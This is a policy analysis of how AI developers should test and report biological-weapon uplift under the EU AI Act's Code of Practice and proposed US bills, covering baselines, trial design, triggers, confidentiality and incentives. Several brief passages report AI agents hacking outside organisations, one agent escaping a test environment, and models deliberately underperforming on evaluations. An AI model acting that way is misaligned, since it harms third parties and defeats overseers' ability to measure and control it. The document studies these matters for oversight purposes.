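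After release, a developer must update its report if it has reason to think that the report's justification no longer holds. Possible reasons include new tools for the model, a near miss, and developments suggesting that the original tests were misleading. An update could therefore be needed if a large outside trial found unexpectedly high uplift. The developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update and then five business days to send it. For its most capable models, it must normally file an update at least every six months.

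The Code doesn't require a separate notice when a developer discovers high uplift. Its deadlines of two to 15 days apply to serious incidents, in which a model has already contributed to harm. Developers must notify the Commission that a model qualifies as having systemic risk, and they must test models during development, but they don't have to submit a model report for a model that never goes on sale. In this respect, Moran's bill would provide an earlier warning.

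The public may see very little of what developers file with the EU AI Office. Developers have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, which CSET criticises as a serious limit on outside scrutiny. California's law, by contrast, gives the public a summary and the state little more. For companies covered by both laws, the two together should produce better information than either would alone.

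### Comparisons with models already on the market

Several passages in the Code compare a model with others, but they don't all use the same baseline. The model report must describe how a developer's models "differ from other models they have made available on the market", which covers only the developer's own models. When a developer gathers background information on a risk, its research may include market analyses "focused on capabilities of other models available on the market", but this is only one of several suggested methods.

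The Code also reduces the duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, known as the safe reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the developer must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. The developer can then skip the outside evaluation, the public summary and the six-monthly updates.

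This is a form of marginal uplift with a restricted baseline. A developer can use a rival's model as the reference only if it has the weights and knows enough about the model to carry out a full risk assessment itself, so it can't avoid the outside evaluation by pointing out that a rival's closed chatbot gives the same help. The restriction seems sensible, because the rival might tighten its safeguards or withdraw its model soon afterwards.

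Small increases could still add up. If each of five new models scored three points higher than the last, and the developer treated each as similarly safe to its predecessor, the fifth would score 15 points above the original, and none of the five would have needed an outside evaluation. To protect against this, a reference model released since the Code must have gone through the full assessment, including the comparison with fixed tiers. This protection is weak if the developer set those tiers badly.

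The security rules have a different baseline. They exempt any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The exemption doesn't cover the model report.

The Act's definition of systemic risk depends on how capable other models are. According to the experts who led the drafting, it covers risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A new model that only matches the most advanced ones is therefore covered, but a capability could stop being covered once newer models surpass it, even if it is as dangerous as before. Uplift measured against internet search would not shrink just because newer models were more capable.

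### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, it can demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. It can also evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

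Further rules, in force since 10 August, cover how companies must give the Commission access to a model and how it appoints independent experts (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). In principle, the Commission could use these powers to commission its own uplift trial, but its capacity is limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), while the experts who led the drafting had called for an AI safety unit of 100.

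Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some leading developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Companies must answer, and those that ignore a second request risk a fine.

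In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported. A month later, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of the Euronews story, says the AI Office had sent both companies requests after finding the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient. These requests cover the same subjects as the August requests, so they may be the same ones.

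Uplift is not among the subjects the Commission has described publicly, although the Article 55 questions may well touch on it. Legal experts also dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, since one of the agents had escaped from a test environment. If the Act doesn't cover models in testing, the Commission may have little power to ask about an alarming result from an uplift trial until the developer is ready to sell the model.

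### GovAI's proposals

GovAI, a research organisation, published its report on biological risks under the Act in October 2026, with Sudarshan, Kara, van der Merwe and Halstead among its authors. It argues that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate these risks, and that this creates three problems for the AI Office. First, evaluations are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. Second, most evaluations concern the standard public product. Third, the office knows little about how companies monitor and respond to new findings about biological risk.

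The report makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas:

- evaluating the biological risks of trusted access programmes;
- setting up processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting after release;
- reporting how well safeguards perform against biological misuse;
- mapping capability thresholds to named responses;
- reporting biological uplift in a standardised format.

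Trusted access means giving selected users a model on different terms from the public, often with fewer restrictions. The Code lists limiting access to vetted users as a way to reduce risk, and it often does. But a vetted biologist who gets a version with fewer filters may receive much more help than an ordinary customer, and someone who stole the biologist's account could get the same help. The Code already requires developers to describe how risks differ between versions of a model. GovAI wants them to evaluate trusted-access deployments specifically.

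The Code also asks for only a high-level description of the safeguards a developer would need at each risk tier. If developers named their response for each tier, the AI Office would know what to expect when a model crosses a threshold. Readers would also regain some of what they lost when Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with more conditional commitments.

A standardised format would need to cover at least the details that make current results hard to compare. The table below is an illustration, not GovAI's template. It uses the invented trial and assumes the developer switched the safeguards off.

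| Field | Entry for the invented trial | Required by the Code now? |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 300 novices, 100 in each group | Yes, as part of how the developer ran the test |
| Task | Harmless stand-in for one step towards a biological weapon | Yes |
| Safeguards | Off | Yes |
| Success with the new model | 33% | Yes |
| Success with internet search alone | 10% | Only if the developer tested it |
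| Success with the best rival model | 30% | Only if the developer tested it |
| Gain over search, with 95% interval | 23 points (12 to 34) | Not explicitly |
| Gain over the rival, with 95% interval | 3 points (−10 to 16) | Not explicitly |
| Result for the trusted access version | Not tested | Only if the developer tested it |

With a common form, the AI Office could see at once from a blank or "not tested" entry that a company never compared its model with internet search, and could ask why. At present, it might have to read hundreds of pages to find this out.

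Still, a form can't make two different tests comparable. If one company asks novices to plan an experiment and another asks them to carry one out, a 23-point gain at the first may be much less worrying than a 5-point gain at the second. The companies would also have to use some of the same tasks. The AI Office may be able to supply these tasks, because it has hired a consortium that includes SecureBio and GovAI to develop biological evaluations, according to SecureBio (2026). GovAI could therefore have some influence over both the tests and the form, which is relevant when judging its recommendations.

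GovAI presents its recommendations as ways to meet the Code's general requirements, but acknowledges that some depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. The office could probably introduce a reporting form through guidance, since signatories accept that they should interpret the safety chapter in line with its guidance on the Act. Requiring uplift trials that way would be harder, because the Code currently lists them only as an example. The experts who led the drafting suggested reviewing the Code about every two years, so the next natural opportunity to revise it would be in 2027.

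Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, suggests a different change to the next version. She argues that developers make many value judgements that look like technical ones, such as OpenAI's decision to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals as correct answers. The AI Office would publish a list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise, and companies would have to disclose and explain their choices. This would work well with a standard format, because a company that reported using a rival's model as its baseline would also have to explain why.

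### Specialised biology models

Even a perfect form would leave out some of the specialised AI models most relevant to biology. These models design proteins or predict how changes to a genetic sequence will affect an organism, whereas chatbots can help people understand and plan laboratory work. Scientists use the specialised models to develop vaccines and treatments, but some could also help an expert design a more dangerous pathogen.

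ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, shows a gap in the rules. Its training took about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model. But ESM3 generates proteins, not ordinary language, so it probably falls outside the guidelines' definition. Even if it counted as general-purpose, its training compute would be well below the 10²⁵ operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

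The AI Act's criteria for identifying systemic risk explicitly mention models that work with biological sequences, but this has little effect if a model must first qualify as general-purpose. In practice, the guidelines reserve that label mostly for models that produce language, images or video. Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* argues that this contradicts the purpose of the Act, and the law firm CMS describes a possible regulatory blind spot in *Could biological AI slip through the regulatory gap?* (2025).

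There are reasons to treat these models differently. Many come from small academic groups that could not produce the kind of report the Code requires. A novice also might not know what to do with a protein design, so the usual novice trial would miss most of the danger. To measure uplift from a specialised model, researchers would need to recruit experts and test whether the model improved their designs for harmless targets. This would test the second half of the Code's CBRN definition, the increase in potential impact, which chatbot tests often neglect.

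The Code covers some of this risk indirectly. Developers must test a general-purpose model with the tools that people are likely to use with it, and the Code lists access to other AI models as a possible source of risk. If a chatbot can operate a protein-design model for someone who couldn't use it alone, the chatbot's developer should test the combination. But nobody has to file a report about the protein model itself, and the reporting rules don't cover its direct use by an expert. The Commission could narrow this gap by adding biological sequences to the kinds of output listed in its guidelines, perhaps with an exemption for small or clearly harmless models.

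### Objections to the burden

Meta refused to sign the Code, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported it. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The complaint about legal uncertainty has some merit, because the safety chapter uses words such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art" throughout, and a company can't be sure that a test it considers adequate will satisfy the AI Office.

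The other main objection is the amount of work. A company that releases several models a year must assess each one, justify its release, file the results and keep the reports current. If hundreds of models eventually exceed the computing threshold, a small evaluation unit will have to spend much of its time reading reports on models far behind the frontier.

The Code already reduces the reporting burden. Small and medium-sized companies can provide less detail, developers can refer to reports they have already filed, and one report can cover several closely related models. The largest companies also do much of the testing anyway for their model cards, so a standard uplift form would add little work for them. Clear fields might also reduce the uncertainty that Meta complained about.

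New human trials would cost much more, and OpenAI could afford them far more easily than a small European developer. The AI Office could require trials only for the most capable models available and accept cheaper tests for the rest. It could also let companies share the cost of the multi-model trials METR proposes, which would test every model on the same task against the same baseline.

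## What should count as reportable uplift

What a duty to report uplift covers depends on what developers compare a model with, whether help built from public information counts, whose abilities matter, whether the model is tested with its safeguards on, and how much evidence triggers a report. People disagree about all of these. Most of the arguments come from debates about whether a company should release a model, and some are much weaker when the company only has to report uplift.

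### The baseline

Defenders of open-weight models are the main proponents of counting only marginal uplift. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed judging an open model by how much risk it adds beyond what closed models and other technology already pose. According to the summary in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), an analyst using this method specifies the threat, examines the risks and defences that exist without open models, and gives evidence of the risk the release would add. The analyst then considers how hard the added risk would be to defend against and states the remaining uncertainty.

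Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats help that is already cheap and easy to get. On this view, blocking such a model would take a useful tool from researchers and small companies, while attackers would use something else. The framework is a joint project of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

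But the argument that attackers would use another dangerous model anyway works only if they know about that model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. A novice may know only the most famous chatbot. Running a large open model takes hardware and skill that using a chatbot doesn't, and two models with different strengths may help more than either alone. A company that compares its model with a rival's also has to judge the rival model's abilities and safeguards from outside, and companies often struggle to judge even their own models.

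Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 considered risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's framework had the strictest test, because a model met the "critical" threshold only if the threat "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models on the same day, each could truthfully say that the threat didn't depend on its own model. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who gets a fatal disease after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough. Each mine operator could argue that its mine made no difference, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

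The other main objection is that the baseline rises with every release. Suppose 10 people in 100 can do a task without AI, and each of four successive models raises the success rate to 1.3 times its previous level.

| Release | Successes per 100 people | Ratio to the previous level | Ratio to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10.0 | – | – |
| First | 13.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Second | 16.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
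| Third | 22.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Fourth | 28.6 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

If the law requires a report when marginal uplift reaches 2.0, no developer has to report, although people are now about 2.9 times as likely to succeed as they were without AI. If the trigger is total uplift of 2.0, the third release requires a report. Even four releases that each multiplied the chance of success by 1.9 would stay below the marginal trigger, though together they would multiply that chance by 13.

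*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. Tse and colleagues also accept this point and want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

Marginal uplift is also much harder to measure. By the sample-size formula used earlier for human trials, a trial would need about 680 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the third and fourth releases. Comparing the fourth release with no AI would take only about 67 per group. An ordinary-sized trial of marginal uplift would usually find no significant difference, even if the difference was real.

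Fixed baselines have their own problems. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* argues that they could handicap a careful developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. The *International AI Safety Report* says marginal analysis can keep interventions proportionate, but only after a company or regulator has set a stable limit on tolerable risk for comparison.

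The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* is harsher, calling marginal risk "yet another excuse to keep building dangerous AI systems". Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths. The comparison is imperfect, because a second unsafe airline endangers more passengers, whereas an attacker who already has one dangerous model may gain little from another.

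The argument for using marginal uplift is strongest when a government is deciding whether to block a model. It is much weaker when the government only requires a report, because a report doesn't restrict access to the model. Officials preparing for attacks need to know how many people could now carry one out, which depends on total uplift. They also need to know marginal uplift to judge whether delaying a particular model would help. It therefore seems best to require both figures and use total uplift to determine when a developer must report.

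Once every frontier model had passed a total-uplift trigger, officials would learn little from the reports. The law could instead require a new report each time the success rate had doubled since the last one. In the example, developers would report at the third release, when 22 people in 100 succeed, and not again until the sixth, when about 48 do. To apply this rule across companies, the regulator would have to track the last reported level, because no company would know all its rivals' unpublished results.

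### Publicly available information

The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded in January 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon, because they "do not provide new information" beyond what was already on the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) cites this in support of its own sceptical conclusion. The exclusions for public information in the American laws and bills rest on the same reasoning. They serve a sensible purpose, which is to avoid requiring a report every time a chatbot repeats a page from a textbook.

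But people can have all the information they need and still fail to use it. Suppose a task requires ten correct choices, and the right answer to each is online among several wrong ones. A novice who picks correctly 80% of the time will get all ten right about 11% of the time. If a model raises the accuracy of each choice to 90%, the success rate more than triples, to about 35%, even though the model has supplied no unpublished facts. Troubleshooting is similar, since the novice has to pick which of many published explanations fits the failure.

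Trials can show how much the public availability of information matters, because participants with and without a model usually both have internet access. If access to the information were enough, those with a model would do no better. Hong and colleagues found roughly this for completion of the core laboratory tasks, but in the computer-based tasks studied by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models succeeded more than three times as often as those without. The commission's argument therefore fits only some tasks, and a developer can't tell which ones by checking whether the facts are public.

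A law that measures uplift against internet search doesn't need a separate exclusion for public information. The control group already has that information, so whatever it contributes doesn't count as uplift. A separate exclusion would also remove the help a model gives by selecting and explaining public information. An exclusion could still be useful in red teaming, where there is no control group and an expert has to judge individual answers. The expert should consider whether a novice would have found and understood the information, not just whether someone had published it.

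If legislators want to treat some help from other companies' models as publicly available, they should probably limit this to downloadable models. A company can restrict or withdraw a hosted chatbot, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Even then, Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run, so not everyone who can download them can use them.

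### Novices and experts

Novices matter because there are so many of them. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and access to materials needed for a biological attack. A model that brought even a small fraction of everyone else up to that level would greatly increase the number of possible attackers. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. They think biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience.

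Help to experts matters because they are more likely to succeed and may be able to do more damage. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the five worrying biology cases Anthropic described in September all involved scientists. These cases suggest that a law concerned only with novices would leave out people who already use these models for sensitive work, though five selected cases can't show which group is more dangerous.

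An average across novices and experts can hide a large effect on either group. In a hypothetical trial with 100 novices and 100 experts in each arm, the model triples the novices' successes from 2 to 6, while 60 experts succeed with or without it. Overall success rises from 31% to 33%, a ratio of less than 1.1. In another trial, each arm has 190 novices and 10 experts. The model triples the experts' successes from 2 to 6, while 19 novices succeed with or without it. Overall success rises from 10.5% to 12.5%, a ratio of about 1.2. Neither trial would reach a reporting trigger of 2.0 unless the developer reported the groups separately.

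Which result is more worrying depends on how many attackers of each kind there are. If 1,000 novices wanted to cause harm and a model raised each one's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, there would be two more successful attacks on average. A model that raised the chance of success for each of ten expert groups from 20% to 40% would also add two. Developers don't know the real numbers, which is another reason to report results for both groups and leave the comparison to a government.

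Skill with AI also matters, and it doesn't always come with skill in biology or hacking. Tse and colleagues divide attackers into four types by what they can do to a model: ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with modest computing power, professional teams that can retrain a model, and well-resourced groups comparable to the developer's own staff. A professional team could remove an open model's safeguards and publish the modified model for ordinary users to download. Testing what an ordinary user can get from the original model would not reveal this risk.

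Developers could reasonably object that testing every kind of actor would take too long. Experts are hard to recruit, and nobody can run a trial with a hostile state's weapons programme. A workable minimum might be to test one group of novices and one of trained specialists, and to report their results separately without a combined average. For state teams, developers would have to rely on expert judgement and say so.

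### Safeguards on or off

Suppose 10 novices in 100 succeed with internet search, 12 with the product on sale, and 33 with the same model after the developer switches off its safeguards. The product makes novices 1.2 times as likely to succeed as internet search does, so the public is not getting much dangerous help today. Without safeguards, the model would make them 3.3 times as likely to succeed. The safeguards therefore remove 21 of the 23 percentage points that the model could add to the success rate.

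Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that reporting test results only with safeguards, or only without them, can mislead. They found that companies rarely tested both ways, and they want companies to disclose both results to approved government bodies. A company that reports only the 1.2, measured with safeguards, hides how much the model would help a thief who ran it without them. If it reports only the 3.3, measured without safeguards, it gets no credit for safeguards that work, and a rival with no safeguards would look equally safe.

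The result without safeguards seems the better trigger, because the result with safeguards can change suddenly even when the model doesn't. If someone publishes a new way around the filters, the figure of 12 in 100 might rise to 30. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that neither use of their products nor theft of the model weights will make attackers significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Tests with the filters on can't support the part of that argument about theft.

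For open-weight models, uplift measured with safeguards on means very little. Ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the help a determined attacker could get. Tse and colleagues report that a small amount of further training can often undo safety training, and that leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have failed in similar ways. They therefore want developers to modify the model themselves before release and test the most dangerous version that others could make.

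Tse and colleagues also think that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor users, suspend accounts or withdraw the model after release. This position is notable because a company that releases open-weight models co-wrote the framework. Defenders of openness can reply that open models also help people who protect networks and study diseases. Tse and colleagues agree, and would let the threshold depend partly on how well society can withstand the harm.

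A duty to report may not need separate thresholds for open and closed models. If the trigger is how a model performs without safeguards, open and closed models with the same abilities would both be reported, and the government could then respond to them differently. The deadline matters more, because a report that arrives after an open release is too late to affect it. Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 shows that there can be time to require a report before the weights are published. The company first let vetted security partners test the model, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

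### What triggers a report

A trial result, a proxy score, expert judgement, or the developer's inability to rule out uplift could trigger a report. Each will sometimes produce a false alarm, meaning a report about a harmless model, and sometimes miss a dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that misses do more harm, so researchers should reverse their usual priorities and worry less about false alarms.

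The table below shows roughly what this would mean for 100 hypothetical models. Without AI, 10% of novices succeed at the test task. Eighty of the models leave that rate unchanged, and the other 20 double it to 20%.

| Trigger | False alarms among 80 harmless models | Misses among 20 models that double success |
|---|---|---|
| Measured ratio of at least 2, with 80 people per group | About 8 | About 10 |
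| Cannot rule out a ratio of 2, with 80 people per group | About 55 | 0 or 1 |
| Cannot rule out a ratio of 2, with 400 people per group | About 8 | 0 or 1 |
| Virology score above the expert average | Up to 80 | Probably few |
| Expert judgement | Unknown | Unknown |

In the second and third rows, "cannot rule out" means that the 95% interval for the ratio includes 2 or any higher value. Under this rule, the small trial clears only about three in ten harmless models, and the larger one about nine in ten. Without such a definition, a company might "rule out" uplift by saying it had seen no convincing evidence of it.

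Companies already act on this kind of uncertainty. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers released models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, before it had determined whether the model had crossed the company's threshold. If the law had required reports only after uplift was proven, the government might not have heard about the decision.

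A proxy score is quick and cheap to obtain, but every current frontier model is likely to exceed the older thresholds, and any that fell short would mostly be models that refused questions or deliberately underperformed. A low score could still save the developer of a weak model the cost of a trial.

Experts can consider things that tests leave out, such as whether a plan is realistic. But panels are small, and a developer usually chooses its own experts. Nobody has compared enough expert ratings with later trial results to say how often the ratings are wrong. A law could require a report whenever any expert on the panel found material uplift, but a developer could respond by appointing fewer experts.

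The size of the trigger matters as much as its type. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, and want trials to have a 95% chance of detecting it. At the control group's success rate in the Active Site trial, that would take about 53 people per group. The trial had about 76 per group, and its interval for the ratio had an upper limit of 2.6, which rules out a fivefold increase for those novices and models but not a doubling. In the rising-baseline example, total uplift would not reach 5 until the seventh release.

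Whether a low trigger is worthwhile depends on the cost of acting on it. As an invented example, if a report costs $100,000 to prepare and review, missing a dangerous model costs $10 million on average, and acting prevents the whole loss, then reporting makes sense whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. Delaying a release at a cost of $5 million would make sense only above 50%. The trigger for a report can therefore be much lower than the trigger for blocking a model. The main limit is the regulator's capacity to read the reports, because an office that receives 55 false alarms may overlook a real warning.

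Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how changes in benchmark scores translate into uplift. A developer could then forecast the uplift from a new model within days and save human trials for spot checks and worrying forecasts. The idea is good in principle, but very few trials exist to learn from so far, and many benchmarks are close to saturation. For now, a simpler rule could have two stages. First, a high proxy score, or an important change to the model's training or tools, would require a brief notice and a trial. The developer would then file a full report unless the trial ruled out uplift above the set level.

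### Is the biological evidence strong enough?

Peppin and colleagues, who included researchers at universities and at the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, argued in 2024 that popular concerns about AI and biological weapons lacked scientific support. They examined four studies of whether language models helped people plan an attack. In one, students with no scientific training used chatbots, but the study did not compare the chatbots with the internet. Studies by RAND and OpenAI did, and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but gave few details. A consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, took part in three of the four studies.

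They also argued that an attacker who has the information must still obtain materials, make the agent and release it. No study had linked better information to success at those later stages. They were equally unconvinced by specialised biology models, which often performed worse than laboratory methods and needed skilled users. They concluded that the harm was a future risk rather than an immediate threat, but warned that dismissing it "would be irresponsible".

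This was a fair reading of the evidence, but the evidence was too weak to be very reassuring. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers who find no significant effect also test whether their results rule out any effect large enough to matter. None of the four studies ruled out such an effect.

Novices with models have since done much better on computer-based biology tasks than novices with only the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute reports the same for writing feasible protocols. These results undermine, at least for planning, the claim that models add little to internet access. In 2024, OpenAI judged that its o1 models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because the models couldn't replace hands-on laboratory skill. A year later, it could no longer confidently rule out that one of its products would help novices.

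The laboratory evidence from the Active Site trial supports the sceptics more, although Rodriguez and colleagues traced part of that result to bad advice, which newer models are less likely to give.

The sceptics' point about later stages has held up best. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Turner, a researcher with about 15 years' experience in and around biodefence, was still examining how far biosecurity tests are from estimating real-world risk. Quite a few scientists also consider existing measures sufficient, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition.

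Weak evidence of uplift is a good argument against banning models, but not against requiring developers to report what they find. Peppin and colleagues wanted trials with clear controls, realistic tasks and transparent methods, and a reporting duty could require all three. They also warned against mandating assessments that lack scientific validity. A law that accepted any benchmark score as evidence of uplift would go against that warning, and after several years of reports a government might still not know whether the models had helped malicious actors.

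## Confidentiality, incentives and outside checks

A report on uplift is most useful to officials when it is specific. They can do more with the finding that a model helps novices choose the right materials for a particular step than with a statement that it "may provide some uplift". But an attacker who read the specific version would learn which model to use and what to ask it about. Lawmakers therefore have to decide who may see which details. They also have to consider developers' incentives, since a company that expects to suffer for reporting a bad result may choose not to look for one.

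### What a report can give away

Most of the details a reader needs to judge a claim reveal almost nothing about how to make a weapon. These include the number of volunteers, the tools the control group had and the share of each group that succeeded. But prompts that defeat the safeguards and transcripts of successful sessions can reveal a lot.

Even a success rate helps an attacker slightly if it is published with the model's name. Some attackers know only the most famous chatbot, and a published government ranking of models by uplift would point them to a more dangerous one.

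How long a detail stays dangerous depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that hosts its own model may be able to block a harmful prompt within days, after which publishing the prompt does less damage. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so the same prompt could remain useful to attackers for years.

The table shows one way to divide a report among readers.

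| Detail | Use to a government | Use to an attacker | Sensible readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes, baseline and success rates | Shows whether the claim is sound | Little, apart from which model to choose | The public |
| The exact task, and where volunteers got stuck | Shows which step to defend | Shows where AI helps most | Government and vetted researchers |
| Transcripts, and prompts that defeat safeguards | Lets officials check the scoring and press for a fix | Can work as instructions | Government, and any developer that needs to fix the same flaw |

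### Secrecy in the two House bills

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, in the U.S. House of Representatives, would keep everything a developer files confidential and exempt from federal, state and local public records laws. The Commerce Department could share it with other agencies, including intelligence and law enforcement, under the same restrictions. The bill doesn't seem to bar Commerce from publishing a warning or an anonymised summary, but it doesn't require either.

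The July text of the FRONTIER Act, also in the U.S. House of Representatives, makes release reports public but lets developers redact them. A developer may remove information to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must describe the kind of information it removed, justify the removal, keep the unredacted report for at least five years and send a copy of it to Commerce.

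These grounds are broad enough to cover an uplift figure. A company could argue that a high success rate would attract attackers, or that a result with the safeguards on would reveal how well its filters work. Readers would know that something was missing, but the bill gives them no way to challenge the omission. Officials can ask for a review of overbroad redactions in licensed verifiers' reports, though the bill has no such review for release reports.

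| Group | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|
| The public | May never learn that a report exists | Sees release reports without the redacted parts, but not the summaries on internal use |
| Researchers | Have no data to check or combine | May see results without the methods needed to check them |
| Rival developers | Get no warning of a shared weakness unless Commerce gives one | See published results, but probably not the details needed to fix a shared weakness |
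| Government | Gets the full report, with limits on its use | Gets the full copy of a release report, with no general bar on using it against the developer |

Keeping the data from outside researchers would eventually hurt the government too. Finding out how well benchmark scores predict uplift requires combining trial results from several companies. If only Commerce has the data, only Commerce can do this, and it may not have the staff. Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to calculate marginal uplift, because they can't see how much their rivals' models already help malicious actors.

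The FRONTIER Act expressly exempts verifiers' reports from the federal public records law, but not the unredacted release reports or the summaries on internal use. Commerce must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and it could probably refuse requests for either type of document under the records law's general exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information. A cautious company might still write less in these documents than it would if the Act clearly guaranteed their confidentiality.

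### Limits on using a report against the company

Moran's bill also restricts what courts and governments can do with a report. Nobody could use it, or any material the company created solely to prepare it, as evidence against the company in a civil, criminal or administrative case. No government could use the information to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it. The bill makes exceptions for preventing or responding to risks to national security or public safety, and for enforcing the reporting duty itself. The company would remain liable for anything others can prove with information they obtained independently.

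Suppose a developer tells Commerce that its new model raises novices' success rate from 10% to 33%, then publishes a model card denying any material uplift. Even if California learned about the federal report, it couldn't use the report to prove a breach of SB 53's ban on misleading statements. It would need to get the trial data another way, such as by subpoena or from an employee. The bill should allow this, because the company didn't collect the data solely for the report.

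The exception for preventing risks probably lets officials demand stronger safeguards after an alarming result. It is less clear whether they could use several years of reports to write general rules, since that would mean using the information to regulate the companies that supplied it.

Read literally, the restrictions might even protect a false report. Lying to a federal agency is generally a crime, but prosecutors would struggle to prove the lie if they couldn't show the report to a court. Commerce could still fine the company under the bill. An exception for knowingly false reports would fix the problem without discouraging honest ones.

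### Why a duty to report can discourage testing

Moran's bill covers what a developer "knows, or reasonably believes", and doesn't require any tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human uplift trial costs $2 million. The company thinks there is a 20% chance of finding reportable uplift, and a report would lead to delays and extra safeguards costing $50 million. Then:

Expected cost of testing = cost of trial + chance of a bad result × cost of reporting it

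= $2 million + 0.2 × $50 million = $12 million

Without a duty to report, the trial would cost $2 million and the company could decide for itself what to do about a bad result. The duty makes testing six times as expensive, and the company can avoid the whole cost by not testing.

This calculation leaves out other reasons companies may have to test, such as preventing harm, reassuring customers or defending themselves in court. The leading developers were running such tests before any law required them to report the results. But the duty to report still gives an undecided company a reason not to test.

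Confidentiality and limits on use make reporting less costly. If they cut the cost of a report from $50 million to $20 million, the expected cost of testing would fall from $12 million to $6 million. This is the best argument for the protections in Moran's bill. The protections would help less if the company mainly feared a delay to its release, because the government could still ask for a delay.

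A duty to test changes companies' incentives more directly by making it expensive to skip the trial. In the original example, a company that cared only about money would skip the trial unless it expected to pay more than $12 million for skipping it. A single fine of $1 million, the maximum under SB 53, would be too small even if the state caught every offender. A fine of $1 million a day would exceed the cost of testing after 12 days.

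A company that must test its models and publish the results is instead tempted to choose a test that finds little. It could recruit people who have never used a chatbot, give them too little time, or pick a task that most of them can do without help. Each of these choices can have an innocent reason, so a regulator would struggle to prove bad faith.

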